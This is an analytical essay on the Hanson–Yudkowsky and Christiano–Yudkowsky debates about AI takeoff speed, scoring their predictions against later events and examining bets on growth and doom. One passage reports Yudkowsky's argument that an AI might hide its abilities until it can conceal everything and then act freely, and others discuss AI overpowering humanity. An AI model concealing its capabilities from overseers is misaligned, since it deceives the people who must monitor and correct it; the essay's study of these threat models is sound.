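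Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude of improvement in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). He suggested that the AI would take some number of years to reach its critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology and by more afterward. So he had rough quantities in mind, though his range for improvement before nanotechnology spanned a factor of ten thousand.

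Hanson was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. An AI that could overpower all humans would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, because there are about that many humans, and it would presumably start far below one person. Yudkowsky was considering the quality of thought. He said that scientists spend most of their mental effort on false leads, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and estimated that correcting this alone would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

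They had no common unit for comparing these figures. An AI might think a thousand times better than a scientist without producing a thousand times as much, particularly if it has to wait for experiments, so a resolution rule would have to specify whether to measure the quality of its thinking or its output.

The day after that exchange, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a one-week takeoff. A two-year takeoff, or about $10^{17}$ serial operations, would still support it. That is a large concession, because two years is within the range that his antiprediction had treated as an unlikely target. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

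The slower version depends much more on secrecy, or at least on other people failing to react. It also brings his speeds close to Hanson's. If the two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology took the full two years, the AI's ability would double every five to sixteen weeks on average. Hanson gave a doubling time of a week to a month for the whole economy, though that measures economic output rather than an AI's ability.

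### What Hanson's view committed him to

Hanson expected emulated human brains before hand-coded AI. He thought reasonable projections of existing trends put emulations two to six decades away, or roughly 2028 to 2068 counting from 2008, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades off. People could check which came first before any takeoff. In 2022, Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson's prediction was looking less likely, because machine learning had progressed much faster than brain uploading.

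He also expected an AI's content to matter more than its architecture. In *Wrapping Up* he defined architecture as a system's most important and least modular features, and content as its many small modular ones. He thought well of Cyc, a project that stored large numbers of common-sense facts in a computer. In an earlier post he had said that expecting human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together make it a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

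Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing that intelligence is mostly architecture and that a well-designed mind could learn what it needed from a small group of programmer-teachers and, later, a large store of electronic data. This disagreement was about how developers would build AI, so evidence on it could appear years before a takeoff.

But Hanson's idea of content was broad. When Yudkowsky asked about human babies, Hanson said that content included anything in an architecture that helps it focus attention well, such as a baby's inborn sense of which patterns to look for. Both men could therefore find support in a general-purpose program that learned from a vast library of human writing, Hanson in the human knowledge the library contained and Yudkowsky in the architecture that learned from it.

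Finally, Hanson expected AI developers to share their gains, so that no single project would get far ahead. He did not dispute Yudkowsky's observation that AI systems in 2008 shared very little, but in *Shared AI Wins* he attributed this to the field being young. He argued that new technologies usually begin with a wide variety of designs, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on common standards. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, because they cared more about writing papers, but he thought commercial developers would try much harder.

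Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that AI developers shared little in 2008, but disagreed about whether this would last. Yudkowsky expected the barriers to sharing to remain until AIs were very sophisticated, perhaps until after takeoff had begun. Hanson expected developers who kept to shared standards to beat those who started from scratch. Anyone who followed the industry could have watched for either outcome, but neither of them said how much sharing would settle the disagreement, or by when.

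## Scoring the debate by later events, from Watson to GPT-4

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to settle their 2008 claims, so when AI began to advance quickly, people had to judge the claims in hindsight. With no bets to check, each side relied on *retrodictions*, claims that a theory would have predicted something already known.

A retrodiction may be right, but whoever makes it already knows the outcome and can easily adjust the theory to fit. Suppose that in 2008 Yudkowsky would have given a 30% chance, and Hanson 20%, that by 2020 a program would learn to play Go better than any human without studying human games. When such a program appears, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in Yudkowsky's favor, and he gains about 0.6 bits. But neither man wrote a figure down. An admirer of Yudkowsky may now sincerely believe that the two theories implied 90% and 10%, which would give him 3.2 bits.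 An admirer of Hanson may think that both theories made the program equally likely, so that Yudkowsky gains nothing. No further fact about Go would show them whose figures are right.

### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011. The transcript in their book begins with both men trying to remember the motion. As Hanson recalled it, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would "soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Writing about the debate four days later, Hanson gave the wording as "much larger" instead of "larger", which would have mattered if anyone had bet on the motion.

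The motion was mainly about locality. Hanson said that Edinburgh had gained some advantage from its early start in the Industrial Revolution but had not taken over the world, and that farming had spread about half through farmers taking new land and half through their neighbours copying them. He said he would expect a more local jump in one case, brain emulation. An emulation is useless until it works, so if computing were already cheap when a team completed the first one, that team could quickly run many copies.

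Much of the debate was about how many insights AI researchers still needed. Yudkowsky compared what cognitive scientists understood with what they didn't, and guessed that about ten major insights were missing. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which he said was a good city because of thousands of small things. The number matters for locality because one team might find the last few of ten insights alone, whereas thousands of small ones would take longer to accumulate and would leak to competitors. Yudkowsky's estimate is hard to check because his only example of the size he meant was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, so two people could count the same decade of research and get very different totals.

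They also argued about Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense facts that Hanson had praised in 2008. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had known too little, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky said that after some fifteen years of work Cyc did not seem to perform even as well as Eurisko, and he called this "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view. Hanson answered that Lenat apparently hadn't put in enough knowledge yet, and later added that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. These explanations may be true, but Hanson had never said how much knowledge would be enough, so he could explain any failure of Cyc the same way.

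Neither man mentioned Watson, the IBM program that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Hanson brought it up in his account afterwards, as a success that came from combining many small contributions. He added that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture contributes little. He was explaining Watson after the fact, but his general claim was also a forecast for the years after 2011, and it became one of the strongest points in his favor.

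The audience voted before and after the debate. Yudkowsky's side went from 45 for and 40 against to 32 for and 33 against, a fall from 53% to 49% of those with an opinion. The drop of twenty in the number of people taking a side was the larger change. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and said the result probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. A listener in the forum thread *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011* found him "hugely more effective" and noticed that he summarised his opponent's arguments before answering them, but had favoured Hanson's side beforehand and couldn't tell how much that mattered. The vote measured how well each man persuaded the audience, which is a poor guide to whether an AI project will dominate the world.

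### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, Fan Hui. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best. Yudkowsky thought this progress in Go supported his side of the debate with Hanson. He also argued that the January result mattered for how soon smarter-than-human AI might arrive. A critic in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* replied that the argument about timing "proves too much", because people could have said the same when programs beat professionals at draughts or chess. Searching through many possible moves had once looked like the core of intelligence too. A commenter in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* counted the success of neural networks against Yudkowsky, because he had been sceptical of them.

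People also disagreed about how surprising the win over Lee had been. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee. A reader who checked found that the forecast on the site Good Judgment Open was 65% on the eve of the match, and 64% on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The reader acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have had another source in mind. AlphaGo's win would have been 2.3 bits of surprise at a 20% chance, compared with 0.6 at 65%.

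The fuller exchange came in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The original AlphaGo had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and DeepMind had trained it partly on games by human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing itself. Goodhill (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero beat its predecessor 100–0 after three days of training.

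Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and still got a stronger player. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent such rapid gains. He also argued that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from a wider market, though he acknowledged that its lead might come partly from Google's special-purpose chips. He added that programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond human players in about two years, without any program needing to redesign itself.

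Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system outgrowing the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, another such tool, and he expected researchers to find more. He added that programmers solve most real problems by combining many tools, and that managing the resulting complexity is usually the hard part. When a reader complained that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence, Hanson said he was treating it as the difference between having $N$ simple tools and having $N+1$.

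Hanson was right that a closed game with perfect information provides little evidence about running an economy. The weakness in his reply is that a person can describe every new system as one more tool, however many arrive. The important question is whether each new tool replaces more of the complexity than the last. As a test of this, one reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI systems kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson similarly said that big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence.

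Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He still claimed credit, arguing that reality had turned out "more extreme" than his own position and so was even further from Hanson's. This argument can be valid. If Yudkowsky had given the event a 10% chance and Hanson 5%, Yudkowsky would score one bit better than Hanson. But someone who had given it 50% would score 2.3 bits better than Yudkowsky. When an event surprises both debaters, it may mainly show that they left out something important.

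### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky made a similar claim about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist" because Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many fields. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. He said that GPT-3 was simpler and generalised more widely than he had expected, so the outcome was again further from Hanson's view than his own view had been.

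1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the book of the debate for the remark about cars and couldn't find it. The closest passage may be in the Jane Street transcript, where Yudkowsky says Hanson's argument requires that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content". A single network that learns to translate, summarise and write code from the same text looks like some evidence for such a trick. It is also roughly what the 2017 reader had asked for, since GPT-3 was mostly a larger version of GPT-2.

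But GPT-3's larger size also fits Hanson's view. In 2011 he had expected AI's abilities to come mainly from computing power and content, and OpenAI got GPT-3 by running an existing method on far more hardware and far more human writing. Yudkowsky's picture of a single scale, with himself at one end and Hanson at the other, hides the fact that GPT-3 supports his view on generality and Hanson's on hardware.

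AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, is relevant to the question of what a superintelligence could do. It predicts the folded shapes of many proteins, often about as accurately as laboratory measurements. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had described an AI that "cracks" protein folding, emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and receives the protein within 72 hours, as a first step towards its own manufacturing. AlphaFold 2 makes part of that story more believable, but Hanson had not objected to that part. He granted that a box vastly smarter than everyone on Earth would be dangerous, and asked how anyone would come to have one. Yudkowsky had also imagined a general AI solving the problem on its way to power, whereas DeepMind's researchers solved much of it with a specialised program.

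### 1a3orn's review

1a3orn, who writes on LessWrong under that name, made the most systematic attempt to score the debate. To avoid picking especially good or bad predictions, 1a3orn used only the book, which covers 2008 to 2013, and only claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. The test was which man's view would have left a believer less surprised. 1a3orn found seven statements and worded each so that Yudkowsky would agree with it and Hanson would not:

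| Statement | Who did better, according to 1a3orn | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly | Modern AI does far more and has no need of Cyc's facts |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, slightly | Emulations look as distant as in 2008, but both men had been very unsure of dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly | Developers settled on neural networks and often reuse trained parts |
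| Improving one AI project won't help others much | Hanson, clearly | A better network design helps with speech, text and images alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson, clearly | Progress since 2012 has depended on enormous growth in computing |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but GPT-4 learned from a vast amount of human writing |
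| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky may never have predicted it |

1a3orn thought Hanson had probably done "a little better" overall, but accepted that other readers might call the debate a draw or a large win for Hanson. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson's rule of relying on ideas with a record of successful prediction had worked well. Hanson had used ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread, whereas Yudkowsky had argued from human evolution that computing power would matter little.

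The hardware result is the most damaging for Yudkowsky. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. According to 1a3orn, the computing power that researchers used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, a total increase of about 65,000 times. Yudkowsky told Ngo that researchers had needed so much because of their cognitive limitations. He may be right, since the history of AI shows how people managed to build it, not the minimum hardware required. But in that case, his estimate did little to help predict what people would do.

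Some commenters defended Yudkowsky. One thought researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the papers explaining modern methods than from a shipment of modern chips. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that such models were much less capable than the largest ones and that nobody could train them on a laptop, whereas Yudkowsky had meant a machine that learns.

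The objections to the score for exchanging knowledge were stronger. 1a3orn's best example was that people can average the internal settings of two image generators and get a working blend of both. Commenters replied that this generally works only when both models began as copies of one partly trained network. Yudkowsky's claim was about AIs that form their concepts independently, which such copies have not done. Other commenters noted that developers had joined separately trained language and vision models, and that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on GPT-4's answers. "Clearly" is too strong, but Hanson still seems closer to right here, because developers share much more than Yudkowsky expected.

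On the value of human knowledge, 1a3orn wrote that the programs for the complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. This was true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota 2 program began with random play and used no human replays, so the Dota 2 example favours Yudkowsky.

Another commenter thought 1a3orn had read Hanson too kindly. Hanson admired Cyc because he believed AI needed people to build in many separate skills and facts, and on that view deep learning should hardly have worked. Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark about learning from raw data, which 1a3orn did not score, supports this complaint.

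Several people thought Hanson and Yudkowsky had both been too vague to score. One reviewer compared them to astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that readers will later take for correct predictions. The reviewer wrote that a forecast may have been astrology from the start if people still argue about whether it came true after its time has passed. 1a3orn partly agreed, and suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky were themselves confused about whether progress would come from many insights or a few.

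That question led to a new forecast. 1a3orn had cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A commenter replied that the main difference was more computing power, and offered to bet that within two to three years a system with extremely simple code, and no more than two concrete insights beyond GPT-3, would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency. Someone opened a prediction market on a version of this bet, with a deadline at the end of 2025.

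The three years ended in mid-2026, and the commenter was right about performance. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version used a standard design with minor changes, and reported scores comparable to GPT-4's. The rest of the forecast is harder to judge. Outsiders can't properly compare efficiency because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design or the computing power used to train it. Meta's design was simple, but a large team had worked on selecting the model's data and refining its answers, and the commenter never said whether such work counts as an insight. The forecast had a deadline but no rule for resolving its most disputed part, although the commenter had just read about this problem.

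### How the choice of statements changes the score

1a3orn's verdict depends heavily on which statements are on the list. The claims about exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements are nearly the same disagreement, as 1a3orn noticed, and likelihood ratios multiply only when the questions are independent. If each clear win is worth two bits, the slight win on brain emulations half a bit, and the two unclear statements nothing, Hanson leads by 6 bits to 2.5, or about 11 to 1. Counting the two sharing claims as one reduces his lead to 4 bits to 2.5, or about 3 to 1. Also counting the "pure fantasy" remark as a clear win for Yudkowsky puts Yudkowsky ahead by half a bit.

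These values are invented, but they show how two defensible changes to the list can reverse the result. A single score is easier to trust than the total. Anyone can read what Hanson wrote about Cyc and see that AI developers did not go on to build on Cyc. To add up the scores, a judge has to decide which remarks in several hundred pages count as predictions, which ones overlap and how confident each man was, all while knowing what happened. 1a3orn acknowledged the risk and invited readers to supply missing statements. It would have been safer for supporters of each man to agree on the list and the weights before anyone scored it, though they too would have known the outcome.

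All seven statements are about how people build AI, and none is about what happens once AI can do that work itself, so Hanson could be right about every one and a hard takeoff could still follow. The sharing he predicted does remove one of the barriers that Yudkowsky expected to keep rivals behind. That makes a sudden lead for one project less likely, though nobody has said by how much.

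## Turning gradual takeoff into a claim about world output

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano defined gradual takeoff numerically. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. Likewise, he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Christiano thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

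Output that doubles in $n$ years grows by an average of $2^{1/n}-1$ a year, which is about 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Christiano put actual growth at 3–4% a year, and the highest recent figure he mentioned was 5.5%, for 2006–2007. At 3.5%, output takes about twenty years to double, and doubling in four years would require growth more than five times as fast.

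The word "complete" matters because any one-year doubling also creates a four-year doubling. If output doubles during 2040, it has also doubled between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040, even if nothing unusual happened in the first three years. The four-year doubling therefore has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. AI Impacts read the criterion this way when comparing it with estimates of past world output.

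A simple model (not Christiano's) shows where the criterion's cutoff lies. Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 units every year, while AI's contribution triples annually. The first one-year doubling begins when AI's contribution reaches 100, since total output then grows from 200 to 400 in a year. Over the preceding four years, AI's contribution grows from 1.2 to 100, so total output grows from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling.

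| Yearly growth in AI's contribution | Output growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result under the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 185% | Gradual |
| 3-fold | 98% | Narrowly sudden |
| 4-fold | 50% | Sudden |
| 10-fold | 12% | Sudden |

Even growth on the gradual side of this line could surprise people. One participant in *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* sketched a path on which AI's economic value doubles every year and world output first doubles in a single year around 2033. With yearly doublings, an AI sector as large as the rest of the economy would have been only a thousandth of that size ten years earlier.

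### What would count for each side

Christiano wins as soon as world output completes a four-year doubling, unless a one-year doubling comes first, in which case Yudkowsky wins. In 2021 Yudkowsky was happy to argue that the one-year doubling would come first, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a doubling of output. He did not expect official statistics to show such a doubling. Without a rule for counting what AIs produce for themselves, a hard takeoff might never settle who won.

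The criterion would be informative if someone could apply it. Christiano gave about a 30% chance to world output doubling in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, and only 10–20% to the stranger world that Yudkowsky imagined. Suppose Christiano gave gradual takeoff 70% and Yudkowsky gave it 5%, a figure invented for illustration. A gradual takeoff would then favour Christiano by 14 to 1, or 3.8 bits. But the criterion has no deadline, and if growth stays near 3%, it will never favour either side. Even if growth had jumped to 19% at the start of 2027, output would not double until the end of 2030.

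Later bets on growth have had better resolution rules. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager on US output per person, adjusted for inflation. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, it is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth.

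The terms specify the official data series, which estimate decides a close result, and that the population includes only human beings. Measuring growth from the peak also addresses Yudkowsky's worry about pandemics. If output falls from 100 to 90 and then recovers to 104, it has grown almost 16% from its low point but only 4% from its peak.

This bet is a poor test of Christiano's view against Yudkowsky's. A win for MacAskill's side would be strong evidence that AI can speed up an economy before it overwhelms everyone. But Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until AI overwhelms everyone, so he agrees with Moll about the growth figures up to that point. Anyone who thinks AI will do little before 2034 also agrees with Moll, so a win for Moll would not distinguish between these views.

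Another bet is meant to count output that official figures leave out. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he will pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in some year by the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Caplan will judge the result himself and has promised to count "weird" production, such as AIs building things in space for their own purposes.

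This would solve Yudkowsky's problem with the solar system only if someone survived to pay him. Karnofsky would win if output quadrupled, whether through twenty years of growth at about 7% or through one enormous jump. He would also win if a catastrophe halved output. The bet is therefore about how much the world will change, and has almost no bearing on how suddenly.

### Can AI progress stay out of the output figures?

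Yudkowsky mainly objected that output might not reflect AI progress until too late. In the follow-up discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew. It adds up a vast number of activities, and a firm that speeds up one stage of production still has to wait for the others.

A reader of Christiano's essay made a similar argument about prices. Suppose people spend $50 on goods that AI makes cheaper and $50 on goods it doesn't, and always want them in the same proportions. If the first group becomes ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs $55, so $100 buys 1.8 times as much as before. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, $100 buys only about twice as much as before. People would actually buy more of whatever became cheap, so the gain could be more than twofold, but AI could improve a thousandfold between these two cases without much effect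 on output.

Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would make the effect smaller still. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day and most of the delay comes from approvals, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. A car that drives itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless on ordinary roads. It could be valuable in a new city designed for such cars, but he didn't believe the authorities would let anyone build such a city.

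Christiano replied that he expected explosive growth to begin in factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines, not in houses and healthcare. Some governments might block these, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Cotra added shipping logistics and chip design, and pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its own chips and no regulator was preventing it. Christiano expected the production of hardware and software, and research on them, to make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI.

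This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would keep AI out of the economy altogether. It is less convincing about timing, because a new factory or power line can take years to build. Christiano also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day changed their minds. In that case, slow adoption would make the takeoff itself sudden, rather than just hide a gradual one from the statistics.

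Whose view the growth supports also depends on its source. Yudkowsky said his model did not rule out AI entering enough separate industries to produce 10% growth, but that this would sound much more like Christiano's forecast. If world output instead rose by about 10% because the production of computing power, previously 2.5% of output, had quadrupled, that felt to him like part of a foom, since AI would be helping to make the hardware it runs on. Under a rule based only on the growth rate, both cases would count as wins for Christiano.

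Yudkowsky also argued that an AI might conceal what it can do. If it could hide only 95% of what its actions meant, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect people to catch it, but once it could hide everything, it could act freely. Its behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. He thought developers might also keep quiet about a system that would attract unwelcome attention but couldn't yet protect the world.

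Christiano did not discuss concealment in the conversation that followed. Concealment seems a better reason to expect a sudden last stage than to expect no growth beforehand. An AI can write software or run a warehouse while hiding its plans, and its owners would want to sell that work. Concealment would prevent years of growth only if AI became good at hiding its abilities before it became good at much that people would pay for.

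The discussion changed Christiano's understanding of Yudkowsky's view. He had assumed that someone who expected a world-ending AI to come out of nowhere would also expect hugely profitable products to do so. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought regulation and inertia would hold the products back. Christiano said this removed most of the disagreements they could easily state, since money was his only general measure of whether an advance was a big deal.

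### The bet Christiano drafted

In a comment under his later post about the Olympiad bet, Christiano tried to write terms that Yudkowsky could win. He gave a 25% chance that real economic growth would exceed 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and judge that the growth came from automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four such years would raise output by at least 46%, so this test is easier to meet than a four-year doubling.

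Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four years of growth to happen first. Christiano suggested two possible signs of this. The economy might grow by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, or it might become clear that AI was improving itself too quickly to leave time for those four years of growth.

Settling the bet on the first sign could give the wrong answer. Suppose growth is 9% one year and then 50% in each of the next four. Yudkowsky would win after the first year of 50% growth. But output would reach five times its starting level without doubling in a single year, which is a gradual takeoff by Christiano's 2018 criterion. Growth would also exceed 10% for four years, as Christiano was betting. The draft needed either a rule for which condition takes priority or a longer wait before paying Yudkowsky.

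Christiano was dissatisfied with the bet. Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, so he would collect only just before the end, under conditions that Christiano called "kind of arbitrary". Removing the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability for the growth but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. Christiano also considered raising the 10% threshold, but that would have lowered his probability, and he guessed that they would learn more from disagreeing about more likely events.

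The deadline also makes the bet partly about when advanced AI will arrive. Christiano could be right about gradual takeoff and still lose because the takeoff began in 2050. If Yudkowsky had given the growth a 5% chance (again an invented figure), its arrival would have favoured Christiano by 5 to 1, or 2.3 bits. If 2045 passed without that growth, Yudkowsky would gain only about a third of a bit, after waiting more than twenty years.

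### Paying the pessimist first

Caplan (2017) published the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. If either man dies, his heirs inherit his side of the bet.

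Let $p$ be the probability that this kind of AI ends the world before the deadline. Without interest, Yudkowsky receives $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − $p$), so the bet breaks even at $p$ = 50%. With a real interest rate $r$, meaning interest after inflation, the $100 could grow for thirteen years before he has to repay anything. The break-even point is then

$$100(1+r)^{13}=200(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

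| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, money doubles in thirteen years, so Caplan saw the wager as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 elsewhere at a real rate of 2%, he would owe about $129 in 2030, and he wouldn't have to repay that either if the world ended. That loan would be cheaper than the bet however likely he thought doom was. Caplan's other investments would also be worthless after the end of the world, so his choice depends mostly on what they would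 earn if the world survived. The break-even formula therefore measures a bettor's beliefs only if he can't get a similar loan or investment elsewhere.

Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief, and that nobody should infer from it that he put the probability of doom by 2030 above 35% or any other break-even figure. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the world's survival.

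Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that Greg Colbourn accepted similar terms in 2026. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. The loan runs for less than four years and costs more than 19% a year in real terms. At a 2% interest rate, the bet breaks even if the probability of doom is about 46%. Colbourn's bet is therefore somewhat better evidence of pessimism than the 2017 bet, though a person might also accept a $250 loss for the publicity. Caplan remarked that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years.

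The outcome of either bet would not be strong evidence about takeoff speed. Humanity could survive until 2030 and still face a hard takeoff in 2031, and AI could kill everyone in 2029 with or without several years of extraordinary growth first. Two people who disagree completely about takeoff speed could therefore give the same probability of extinction by 2030.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could have applied advance payment to the growth criterion instead. Christiano would pay $100 now, and Yudkowsky would repay a larger sum if output doubled over four years before it first doubled in one. With the probabilities of 70% and 5% used earlier, and ignoring interest, Christiano would expect to gain if the repayment was above $143 and Yudkowsky if it was below $2,000, so they could have agreed on a sum in between. Yudkowsky would keep the $100 if that growth never came, but onlookers would not learn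 that he had been right until the sudden takeoff had begun.

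## The 2021 search for questions on which the camps disagreed

Yudkowsky could not win a bet on world output until the world was ending, so he and Christiano needed questions that would resolve sooner. They looked for some in an online chat on the night of 14 September 2021. A week later they spent most of a day on the search with Cotra, and it continued in the comments after the chats were published. They raised more than twenty questions, and one, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, led to a bet.

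### Who owed whom a prediction

Christiano began by objecting to Yudkowsky's comment on *Takeoff speeds* that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 caught people who accept such arguments "flatfooted". He thought that anyone who says this must have a better way of forecasting than extending trend lines, and that a better method should outperform extrapolation on some question before the end of the world. He asked Yudkowsky to name one. Yudkowsky could pick any quantity or yes/no question, Christiano would forecast it mostly by extrapolation, and Yudkowsky could bet against the forecast. Christiano argued that if their methods gave the same answer to every question until the end, neither could have a better track record.

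Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the years before the end. He compared AI's development to something rising through turbulent air, and said his confident claims were about what happens above the turbulence. Until then, he would use the same techniques as any good forecaster. If Christiano expected Moore's law to stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky did too, because he had no special knowledge of it. He added that Christiano could earn credit without an opponent by publishing forecasts that beat the market.

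People can sometimes foresee where a process will end without knowing its path. For example, they can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom. But they trust that forecast because they have watched other marbles. Christiano asked whether AI was the only case Yudkowsky had thought about in which a deep cause would predictably overturn a surface trend. He found it odd that such a truth should exist only for AI.

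A commenter later offered an example from economics. Economists had fitted the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment, to past data. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately developed theories to explain the relationship, and Friedman correctly predicted that it would break down in the next recession, as it did in 1973–75. This is the kind of success Christiano was asking for, in which someone uses a causal model to predict which trend will break. Another commenter doubted that the example was evidence against the gradualists, who expect smooth progress mainly where many people are working hard to improve the quantity being measured.

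Christiano seems right about the track record. If Yudkowsky knows only the end point, he can't count AlphaGo or GPT-3 as successes for his method, since he didn't forecast them any better than other people did. Yudkowsky is right that Christiano could build a record alone, but that record would show whether Christiano can beat the market and would be little evidence of which of them understands takeoff better.

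### Revenue, share prices and spending

In August 2021 OpenAI released a new version of Codex, a model that writes computer code. Christiano thought its value might start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He said he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. Christiano didn't want those terms, because he too thought Codex might fail to make money, and only a large upward jump would surprise him. He preferred to bet on whether its annual value would be above or below an agreed number.

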